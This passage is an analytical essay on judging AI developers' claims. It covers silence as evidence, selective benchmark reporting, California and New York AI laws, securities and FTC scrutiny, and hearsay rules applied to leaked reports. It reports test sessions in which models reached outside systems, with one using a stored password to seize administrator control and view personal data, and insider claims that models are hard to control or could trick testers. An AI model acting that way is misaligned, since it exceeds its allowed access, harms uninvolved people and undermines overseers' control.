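If buyers expected Marram to stay silent whatever its figure, they would estimate 50%, so Marram would do better to publish a figure of 90%. Buyers can work this out, so they take silence to mean one of the lower four figures and reduce their estimate to 40%. Marram would then publish 70% too, and the reasoning continues until silence can only mean 10%. Economists call this unravelling. The buyers' suspicion leads Marram to publish without a regulator forcing it to.

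AI companies still withhold a great deal. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they studied disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions, although in theory the company with the least overlap had a strong incentive to do so. Unravelling fails for several well-understood reasons.

Marram might stay silent because publishing could mean paying for an audit or giving away its methods. Suppose this would hurt it as much as a 25-point drop in buyers' estimate of its figure. If its figure were 30%, publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 5%. It would rather stay silent, even if buyers then assumed its figure was 20%, the average of 30 and 10.

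Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the audience may not know whether the speaker has the information. Suppose buyers think there is an even chance that Marram never counted its false alarms, and Marram can't prove it didn't. Some of the companies that stay silent then have nothing to report, and their true figures average 50%. Buyers who hear nothing therefore estimate about 41%, so Marram gains by hiding a 30% or a 10%. If buyers were 90% sure that Marram had counted, they would estimate about 24% on hearing nothing, and Marram would publish the 30%. A missing result is much easier to interpret once you know whether the developer ran the test.

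The audience may also fail to draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. With full unravelling, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

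The senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, which they predicted accurately on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of blanks, which rewards hiding. Suppose, for example, that senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s. The hidden numbers then average 1.33, so a receiver who guesses 2 at every blank guesses two-thirds of a point too high on average. That guess benefits senders who hide a 1 and doesn't hurt those who hide a 2.

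Readers of AI announcements probably do worse than these receivers. The receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, but readers often don't know that a developer ran a test, and they seldom learn later what the developer left out. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### Reading the gaps in an announcement

A developer's silence about a number is most revealing when the developer must have the number, could publish it without harm, and would want people to know it if it were good. The number of false alarms often meets all three conditions. If Marram announces that Tern found 200 confirmed flaws, somebody at Marram confirmed them and also knows how many of Tern's reports turned out to be wrong. Publishing that count would not help attackers. Marram most likely left it out because it would make the result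 less impressive, though Marram may have checked only the most promising reports and not know the overall rate.

Silence about the number of attempts is also evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Tern found the flaw at the first attempt and that it needed many. She expects that Marram would mention a first-attempt success 80% of the time and would never volunteer a large number of attempts. If the announcement doesn't mention attempts, the probability of a first-attempt success falls from 50% to about 17%, which is 0.1 divided by 0.6. This kind of omission doesn't weaken the Riemann proof itself, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it, but the proof is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

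Choosing which benchmark results to publish can make luck look like a real lead. Suppose that Tern and its rival Plover are equally good, that Marram compares them on twelve independent tests, and that chance decides which model leads on each. Tern will lead on at least five tests about 81% of the time, so Marram can usually publish a table of five wins. If Marram had chosen five tests in advance and run only those, Tern would have won all five only about 3% of the time, but the table would look the same.

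A reader can partly correct for selective reporting by comparing a developer's new results table with its last one and with its rivals'. A developer that reported a test for its last three models but omits it for the new one very probably still ran it. It may have dropped the test for an ordinary reason, such as flawed questions or scores so high that the test no longer separates models, but it could give that reason in one sentence.

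A missing figure is much weaker evidence about any one company when no company in the field publishes it. The silence on overlap between training data and test questions is consistent with an industry where publishing has drawbacks for companies and few customers ask. Readers should discount every company's scores somewhat, but should not assume that a particular company has the worst overlap of the thirteen.

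Developers also have honest reasons to withhold information. Marram should not name the pump controller until the controller's maker has fixed the flaw. Marram may also want to keep its prompts and tools from competitors, or it may plan to publish a test it has not finished. But the reason should apply to the specific information withheld. Security justifies withholding the attack but not the number of attempts, and an unfinished test is a poor reason to withhold details when the headline already states the result.

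A company's announcement that it is withholding a model doesn't by itself show whether the model is strong or weak. Mills cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their most powerful internal models can be safely released. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". If this is right, outsiders who assume that a company sells its best models will underestimate what it can build. But calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also flattering, and a company with a disappointing model could use the same words.

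### The inference that courts draw

Judges reasoned this way long before economists did. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as a stone of the finest quality. The case illustrates the last row of the table above, with a defendant who certainly had the evidence and could easily have shown it.

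Modern courts call this reasoning an adverse inference and limit it in ways that closely match the failures of unravelling. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court tied it to evidence that a party has a special power to produce, which addresses Dye's worry that the silent party may have nothing. When a party loses electronic records, federal rules let a US court tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the court finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Courts also generally refuse to draw the inference when a party keeps its lawyer's advice confidential, because they don't want to punish silence that the law protects. Trade secrets get less protection. A judge will often order a company to hand them over under strict confidentiality, so a company in court can't use them as a complete excuse.

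Outsiders can use the same reasoning, but they lack a court's power to compel evidence. A party to a lawsuit has a duty to produce evidence and a chance to explain a gap, while Marram owes a newspaper reader neither documents nor explanations. A reporter should therefore ask Marram for the false-alarm count before drawing any conclusion from its absence. If Marram declines, the reporter can print that it declined and may privately suspect that the count is bad, but the claim "Tern raises mostly false alarms" would still need separate evidence.

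### California and New York

A company's statement is stronger evidence when the company can be penalized for lying. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, a frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own published safety framework. The law excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law.

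The wording covers exaggerated danger as well as understated danger. A company that falsely claimed its model could design a biological weapon would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, as would a company that falsely denied it. The ban isn't limited to models on sale, so it also covers statements about unreleased ones.

The penalties are small. California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, though the ban also covers smaller ones. A California Assembly analysis of the bill records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight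 minutes. A fine of that size would hardly deter a large developer, but the prospect of investigators reading its internal test results, and of headlines about a lie, might.

SB 53 also helps with the problem of silence by requiring companies to disclose information. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers then at least know that the information exists, which Dye's audience could not tell.

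The duty is weakest for models that stay inside the company. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but doesn't have to publish it. An outsider therefore can't infer anything from the lack of a public report on an unreleased model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while California's law was still a bill, contrasted that deadline with California's 15 days. A short deadline leaves a company less room to say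 it is still investigating. But incident reports in both states go to officials, so the public may hear nothing even when a company has complied.

### Investors and the FTC

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and the company raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). To sell the shares, it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in that document, or a material omission that makes it misleading, without showing that the company intended to deceive. For later statements, such as a launch announcement that moves the share price, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

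Anthropic's IPO filing shows that legal liability can lead a company to disclose bad news. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes failures that Anthropic had not disclosed before. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, human error left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. This account deserves considerable belief because Anthropic had little commercial reason to volunteer it, and inventing such specific details in a filing would be dangerous. The company's statement that it found no evidence of models trying to evade oversight is weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard the company looked.

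The general warnings in the filing carry much less information. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. One of the warnings is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A company's lawyers would include that sentence whether they thought the danger was large or small, because investors can sue over a missing warning but hardly over an unnecessary one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it would be a mistake to cite it as an admission that Claude is about to take such actions.

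Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI in its IPO filing and wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law calls for this focus on investors because it is meant to protect people who buy shares.

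The law also often permits silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the main anti-fraud provision for statements to investors, although a half-truth can. If Marram were a listed company, it could generally stay silent about Tern's false alarms. But it could be liable for saying that Tern "rarely" raises them when half its reports are false, provided that investors would care.

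The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has started to examine the same companies from a consumer protection perspective. At the end of September, Walker (2026) reported on an investigation in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Two weeks later, the FTC issued civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), says Curi's unnamed source described each demand as more than 50 pages long and covering marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. Almazora notes that Anthropic disclosed its own demand in the prospectus,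 so the evidence that Anthropic received one no longer depends on an unnamed source.

The FTC's demands affect companies' incentives, but they aren't evidence that any particular claim was false. A marketing department that expects the FTC to compare its next announcement with the company's internal test results has more reason to be accurate than it had in the summer. Readers have less reason to trust announcements made before the companies knew of the inquiry, although investigators may still expose any that were false.

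### Claims these rules do not reach

Most of Marram's claims about Tern would fall outside SB 53. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The claim "Tern cannot write a working attack on a pump" might concern such a risk if the pumps served a large city. The claims "Tern finds 60% of the flaws in pump software" and "Tern beats a professional auditor" usually would not.

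Securities law applies to ordinary boasts only if they would matter to a reasonable investor, and one benchmark score seldom matters much at a company worth $1.5 trillion. US law also largely protects a listed company's forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and attaches meaningful warnings, so "Tern will halve pump failures" would be fairly safe. Courts tend to treat vague praise as salesmanship that no sensible investor relies on.

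The FTC is best placed to act on claims that help sell a product to the public, and it expects advertisers to have evidence before they make such claims. A research post about a model that nobody can buy is a harder case, even if it makes the company's other products look better. A developer can therefore announce a striking result from an unreleased model with little legal risk beyond its duties to investors, as long as the announcement mentions no danger and promotes no product. Readers have less reason to believe such an announcement unless the company also publishes something they can check.

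### How liability makes companies say less

Saying nothing is the simplest way to avoid a false statement, but legal limits can also keep a statement short. When Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, it added little beyond a warning that the offering depended on market conditions. It published the notice under a securities rule that allows only a short list of facts, so the notice's brevity is not evidence of evasion.

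The same worry came up in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One side feared that a penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk would teach companies to avoid the subject. One reply was that companies already had reasons to avoid it, to which the fair answer was that they can always have more. The post's writer thought the penalty worthwhile as long as companies must also make reasonably detailed statements, and believed that SB 53 probably requires this. That seems right for catastrophic risk, although a "summary" can give very little detail.

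The reader in the earlier example gave Marram's claim a probability of 0.3, and thought Marram would announce it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Suppose a new penalty cuts the 0.2 to 0.05, but also leads nervous lawyers to stop many true announcements, cutting the 0.9 to 0.5. The likelihood ratio of an announcement rises from 4.5 to 10, so hearing one now raises her probability to 0.81 instead of 0.66. Silence now lowers it only to 0.18, instead of 0.05, because Marram no longer announces nearly every success. The penalty therefore makes Marram's announcements more credible but less frequent, and its silence less informative.

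Lawyers can also approve an announcement after removing the number. "Tern finds 60% of flaws" then becomes "Tern shows strong potential in infrastructure security", which is too vague for a regulator to prove false or for a water utility to learn anything from.

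## What hearsay rules teach about second-hand reports

Many people learn of a developer's announcement only from a news story, or from a post about the story, and the story sometimes relies on unnamed company insiders. Courts have long dealt with this kind of evidence, sometimes badly. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) describes Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in 1603. The Crown relied on a confession by his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, who Raleigh believed had since taken it back. Cobham was in a cell nearby, but the Crown refused to bring him to court. It did call a boat pilot, Dyer, who testified that a man in Lisbon had told him Cobham and Raleigh would cut the king's throat. Nobody could ask the man in Lisbon how he knew, but the jury convicted Raleigh in less than fifteen minutes.

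Rule 801 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Suppose a water utility sues the maker of its pump controllers and shows the court Marram's launch page. The page is hearsay if the utility uses it to prove that the controller has a flaw, but not if the utility uses it only to prove that somebody had warned the maker, because the warning matters whether or not it was true. This is much like the distinction between "Tern found a flaw" and "Marram says that Tern found a flaw".

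### What cross-examination could expose

*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) includes a note by the drafters of the federal rules on how testimony can go wrong. A witness may have misread the event (perception), forgotten part of it (memory) or described it badly (narration). Lawyers sometimes add that she may be lying (sincerity). To expose these faults, courts prefer witnesses to testify under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination by the other side's lawyer.

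Tribe's *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974) arranges the four weaknesses on a triangle. The lower left corner is what the speaker said, the top is what she believed, and the lower right corner is what happened. A listener has to infer the speaker's belief from her words, then infer the event from her belief. Ambiguity and insincerity can undermine the first inference, and bad memory and faulty perception can undermine the second.

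Suppose a Marram engineer tells a reporter, "Tern found the flaw without help." She may mean only that nobody helped with the last step. She may own shares and be exaggerating. She may have forgotten the failed attempts in the spring, or she may never have known that a colleague pointed Tern to the right file. A reporter can ask about all of this but, unlike a cross-examiner, cannot insist on answers.

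The triangle also applies to actions that carry a message. In 1971 James Schlesinger, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. Tribe pointed out that his willingness to go is evidence only that he believed the test was safe, and weak evidence even of that, because he was apparently trying to calm public fears. He might also have been sincere but wrong about the data. A developer that publicly withholds a model is also sending a message through an action, in this case that the model is dangerous.

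### Second-hand statements that courts accept

The federal rules' drafters did not want to exclude all hearsay. They wrote that if a court must choose between imperfect evidence and none, it would be "clear folly" to choose none every time. *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (Sevier, 2023) counts nearly thirty exceptions in the rules, and several of them suit news about AI well.

Rule 801(d)(2) lets one side in a lawsuit use the other side's statements against it, including statements its employees made about their work while they worked there. The usual reason is that a party cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee who kept a wolf at his home left his boss a note saying the wolf had bitten a child. He had not seen it happen, but the appeals court allowed the note as evidence against both him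 and the centre.

The rule only allows a party's statements to be used against it, so the centre could not have relied on its own note that Sophie was gentle. Readers can likewise use Anthropic's 4.4% figure against its headline claim without accepting its praise of the model. But the rule is based more on fairness than on reliability. A Marram engineer who posts that "Tern can break anything" may, like Sophie's keeper, be repeating what he has heard.

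In April, Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent Congress an amendment to a related rule, on witnesses who contradict their earlier statements. From 1 December, the earlier statement can count as proof even if the witness did not make it under oath, as long as the witness testifies and the other side can ask about it. Reporters can do something similar by putting an old claim to a chief executive and printing the answer.

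People seldom lie in ways that hurt themselves. Rule 804(b)(3) therefore allows a **statement against interest**, which is one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The rule applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a deputy had caught a man named Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson, then refused to testify. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider each remark in such a confession separately and admit only those that really harm the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine harmed him, but he may have named Williamson to help his own case.

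Readers should likewise judge each part of a corporate confession separately. Anthropic admitted in its IPO filing, against its own interest, that models had reached outside systems, but this admission does not make the accompanying reassurance about oversight more credible.

A company depends on its routine records, so it has good reason to keep them accurate. The business records exception to the hearsay rule, Rule 803(6), admits a record that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that it is untrustworthy. The Supreme Court set a limit in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), when it refused to let a railroad use an engineer's statement about a collision at a level crossing. The engineer had given the statement to a railroad official after the collision and died before the trial. The Court excluded it because its main use was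 in litigation, not in running trains.

Every morning Marram's staff log each of Tern's reports, including false alarms, and that log is an ordinary business record. The case study that Marram's marketing department commissions for the launch is closer to the engineer's statement. System cards fall somewhere in between. Developers publish them routinely but write them for regulators, customers and critics, so the records behind a card would be better evidence than the card itself.

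Hearsay rules make an exception for public records because officials usually have a duty to report accurately and no stake in the outcome. In civil cases, Rule 803(8) admits factual findings from a legally authorised investigation unless something suggests they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed into evidence a Navy investigator's report on a fatal training flight, including his opinion that the pilot had probably made a mistake.

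Much of what agencies know about AI models comes from the developers. If Marram sends California a summary of its risk assessments, the state's file proves little more than that Marram sent it. A government institute that ran its own tests can report first-hand findings, although these still depend on the access it had.

Under Rule 805, each layer of hearsay within hearsay needs its own exception. New York's highest court had already applied the same logic in *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), where a policeman had written a report of a fatal crash from what bystanders told him. The court excluded the report because the bystanders, unlike the policeman, had no duty to be accurate. Similarly, a newspaper's care in reporting what a source said does not make the source reliable.

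Errors also accumulate as people repeat a claim. If each of three people has an independent 90% chance of passing it on intact, it has about a 73% chance of arriving intact. With five people, the chance falls to about 59%.

**The residual exception.** Rule 807 admits hearsay that fits none of the listed exceptions if it has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is better evidence on the point than anything else the party can reasonably obtain. *Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance* (1961) helped to inspire the rule. The clock tower of the courthouse in Selma, Alabama, had collapsed, and the county blamed lightning because some of the timbers were charred. The insurers produced a local news story from 1901 about a fire in the building. The court admitted it, reasoning that a small-town reporter had no motive to invent a courthouse fire and would have been embarrassed at once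 for doing so.

A news story about an unreleased model usually lacks the protection of readers who can check it for themselves. Rule 807 requires a party to give the other side the speaker's name, so it excludes statements from anonymous sources.

### Test logs and other machine output

Only a person can make a "statement" under Rule 801. As Sevier explains, neither a police dog's bark nor an algorithm's output counts. internetcases (2025) describes *Malia v. State Farm*, a lawsuit in which an insurer relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and AI. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay, but the court disagreed, observing that the report contained raw data from a machine or algorithm.

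By this reasoning, a log entry recording that a pump controller crashed at 14:02 during Tern's test is not hearsay. A court would instead ask whether the log is genuine and whether the system that made it produces accurate results. Outsiders nearly always get a slide with a claim like "Tern finds 60% of flaws" rather than the log. That claim is different because somebody at Marram chose the programs, judged the findings and calculated the percentage.

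Language models complicate this because their logs contain sentences. If Tern wrote "I confirmed the flaw", the sentence would read like testimony and could be false, but the hearsay rule would not cover it. Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, called courts' treatment of machines "intellectually incoherent" because courts variously treat machine output as hearsay, physical evidence or part of a human expert's method. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

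Federal rulemakers preferred to treat AI output like expert testimony. Their proposed Rule 707 would require a party that offers such output without an expert to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. Judge Furman explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

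Rule 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Furman's committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 after mixed public comments but did not recommend adopting it, and in June the committee above Furman's sent the draft back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. The rulemakers scheduled a symposium for October on whether they need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

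The redraft is still useful to outsiders because its explanatory note lists what a judge should look for. The list includes tests in conditions like those of the case, results that others can reproduce or audit, evaluation by bodies independent of the developer, and whether those evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. An unreleased model would do badly on most of these points. This is unfortunate because people with access can rerun a machine many times, which they can't do with a human witness.

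### "Our model is too dangerous to release"

Suppose a developer, Marram, announces that its model Tern is too dangerous to release. In court, whether this counts as an admission depends on who offers it as evidence. If thieves stole Tern and used it to stop a city's pumps, the city could quote the announcement against Marram to show that the developer knew the risk. If investors sued Marram for exaggerating Tern's abilities, Marram could not offer the same announcement as proof that Tern was powerful.

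The against-interest test is more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the company's announcement. A statement passes if a reasonable company would make it only if it believed it. The announcement as a whole plainly fails, since it flatters the company as well as accusing it. *Williamson* suggests judging each statement in it separately.

| What the announcement implies | What it does for Marram | How to treat it |
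|---|---|---|
| Tern is extraordinarily capable. | Attracts investors, recruits and future customers | As advertising |
| Somebody could use Tern to stop pumps. | Impresses buyers, but may bring regulators | As a claim that needs details |
| Marram cannot reliably control Tern. | Frightens customers and invites lawsuits | As close to an admission |
| Marram is holding Tern back out of responsibility. | Improves its reputation | As advertising |

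The best way to tell an admission from an advertisement is by how much it costs the company. Suppose Marram calls Tern dangerous and withholds it from sale for six months, giving up $200 million in earnings but gaining publicity worth $50 million. If Marram did not believe Tern was dangerous, it would lose $150 million by bluffing. But if Tern is so expensive to run, or so disappointing, that sales would earn only $20 million, the bluff would gain Marram $30 million. The claim is therefore least credible from companies that would earn little by selling the model.

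Outsiders can't see these figures, but they can ask whether Marram has the computing capacity to serve customers, whether a rival already sells something similar, and whether selected customers are paying for access. Restricted sales don't prove bad faith, since giving defenders a head start is a sensible precaution, but they do make the sacrifice smaller.

A claim is also better evidence if it is specific enough to dispute. A controller's maker could dispute "Tern wrote working attacks on four of the ten controllers we tried", but not "Tern frightened us". A warning that Marram gave to a regulator in private, months before it needed investors, is better evidence than one on a launch page, and so is conduct that Marram never meant anyone to notice. The drafters of the hearsay rule excluded such conduct from the definition because people who aren't trying to communicate have much less opportunity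 to deceive. If Marram quietly postponed a training run and moved Tern off its shared network, it probably believed Tern was dangerous.

Even a sincere warning can be mistaken. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing fear of misuse. It released the model about nine months later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the original worry was a stunt, but it does show that outsiders should treat "the company believes its model is dangerous" and "the model is dangerous" as separate claims, the first of which is much easier to establish.

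### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

What AI developers do quietly usually becomes public through leaks, and the largest recent leak concerns this subject. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, for her Axios report on a dispute at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their strongest internal models can ever be sold. A claim in the report passes through several people before it reaches a reader.

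| Link in the chain | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| From tests and meetings to the sources | Knowledge that no outsider has | Whatever the sources did not see, forgot or had a motive to shade |
| From the sources to Mills | A reporter who can question them and compare accounts | Most names, jobs and exact words |
| From Mills's notes to the article | The companies' replies and some public examples | How many sources support each claim, and how they know |
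| From the article to its headline | Nothing | Disagreement among the sources |
| From the article to other outlets | Nothing, unless they do their own reporting | Conditions and context |

The last two losses are easy to see. The article says that many employees no longer believe the models can be safely released, while some insiders think the problem is fixable, but the headline calls the models "too powerful to ever release". About ten hours later, Tom's Hardware published its own version, *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026). Mills had quoted a researcher who said that models would be able to trick people "if we continue trying to make models much smarter". In the Tom's Hardware summary, this prediction about future models became a claim about present ones, with a source saying that the unreleased models "could trick human testers successfully". The page also included a question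 about whether this was the beginning of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

No US court would accept the article as proof of what it describes. Its sources are mostly anonymous, so it would not qualify under Rule 807, the exception for hearsay shown to be trustworthy. Statements by current employees might be admissible against their employers, but under Rule 801 a statement cannot by itself prove that the speaker worked there. The companies' lawyers also could not attack the credibility of people they can't identify.

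In place of these safeguards, readers have Mills's judgment and Axios's reputation. These offer some assurance, because she knows who the sources are and would suffer if they turned out to be impostors. Two dozen sources are also harder to invent or misread than one. But they may not have made two dozen separate observations, since colleagues go to the same meetings and repeat the same rumours, and their agreement is weaker evidence if it has a common origin.

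The sources had conflicting incentives. Employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs, which makes their statements somewhat like statements against interest. But some of them want their companies to stop training new models, and a frightening story helps that cause. Anthropic's shares had been trading for five days, and an employee who owned some might have expected the story to lower the price by suggesting delays, or to raise it by suggesting astonishing technology. The leak is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the official danger claim.

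The report strongly supports the claim that people in and around both companies are arguing about whether to release their best models. The sources are well placed to know this, and neither company denied it in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned delaying training of a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay could hurt the company, and the statement is specific enough for someone to contradict.

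The claim that both companies have much stronger models in reserve is also well supported, because mathematicians can examine proofs that unreleased models helped produce. Mills cited past security incidents involving unreleased models. These show that control has sometimes failed, but not how often.

Her sources' most alarming claim, that the strongest models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, needs more caution because the article does not describe the tests, say how many failures there were or explain what part the sources had in the tests. A careful person could say that insiders told Axios this, and could reasonably worry about it, but could not state it as fact. The article also gives no total against which to judge "many employees". Two dozen people would be a small share of two companies with thousands of staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere.

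Some of the best evidence in the article comes from a named source. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making its models behave as intended, wrote publicly in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was an employee writing about his own job, so a court could admit the statement against Anthropic. A reporter can also ask him what he meant.

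### Exclude or weigh?

Jeremy Bentham thought courts were wrong to exclude weak evidence. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he accepted that hearsay was inferior and wanted the original speaker questioned whenever possible. But he argued that a judge could hear weak evidence and discount it, without losing whatever truth it contained. The usual reply is that jurors won't discount it enough.

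Experiments give that reply little support. In the first of two studies, Sevier gave mock jurors a hypothetical criminal case, and they discounted the evidence by the same amount whether the witness or the absent speaker had some weakness. In the second, they discounted hearsay more as the number of layers grew. Sevier also describes, in a review of three decades of such research, an experiment in which mock jurors were harder on hearsay when a lawyer seemed to be protecting the speaker from damaging questions than when the speaker was unavoidably absent.

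These results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to news. They show that people discount hearsay, but not whether they discount it by the right amount. The mock jurors also knew they were supposed to evaluate evidence, and the experimenters had made the layers of hearsay visible. Somebody scrolling past a headline hasn't been asked to do this and may not realise there are any layers.

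Sevier would base the hearsay rule on dignity instead of accuracy, because people should be able to face and question those who accuse them. That argument still has force outside court, so a reporter who publishes anonymous accusations against a company should describe them in enough detail for the company to answer, and should print the answer.

England and Wales adopted an approach much closer to Bentham's. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, civil courts there do not exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay. A party must give notice that it intends to use hearsay, and the court can let the other side call the original speaker for cross-examination. The judge then decides how much weight to give the evidence. Under the Act, the judge may consider whether the party could reasonably have produced the speaker, how soon after the event the speaker made the statement, and whether the report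 passed through several people. The judge may also consider whether anyone involved had a motive to mislead, whether the statement was edited or made for a particular purpose, and whether anyone tried to prevent a proper assessment of its weight.

The Axios report does fairly well on some of these questions. Mills had a good reason not to name sources who could lose their jobs, and those sources were describing a current dispute. The report does worse on layers of hearsay, motives and editing. An English judge might therefore give it real weight as evidence that the dispute existed, but much less as evidence of what happened in the tests.

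The drafters of the US rules considered letting judges weigh hearsay case by case but rejected the idea because they thought it would give judges too much discretion, make rulings unpredictable and complicate preparation for trial. These concerns are sensible for trials but have little bearing on how people read newspapers. Excluding hearsay also makes more sense in court because a court can often order the original speaker to appear, while a reader who ignores a second-hand report usually gets nothing better in its place. Readers also don't have to reach a final verdict, so they can hold a belief with 60% confidence and revise it later.

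The public should therefore use hearsay rules to weigh second-hand reports rather than exclude them. A reader can ask who saw the event, how many people the account passed through, and what each of them stood to gain. Anyone who repeats a second-hand claim should also repeat its chain of sources, so that "insiders told Axios that the models are hard to control" does not become "the models are out of control."

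## Results that anyone can check without trusting the developer

Readers don't need to weigh sources when a developer publishes a result they can check for themselves. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn takes twenty-three attempts, but anyone who has been given the answer can check it with one multiplication. The check works even if the person who supplied the answer was dishonest, and however many people passed it on. As the numbers get longer, finding the factors becomes much harder than checking them, and RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that difference.

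### Two record factorisations

In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of long numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, printed the 260-digit challenge number and both factors the same day. A computer can multiply the factors in far less than a second, and a reader can check the last three digits of the product by hand, because they depend only on the last three digits of each factor. The factors end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199.

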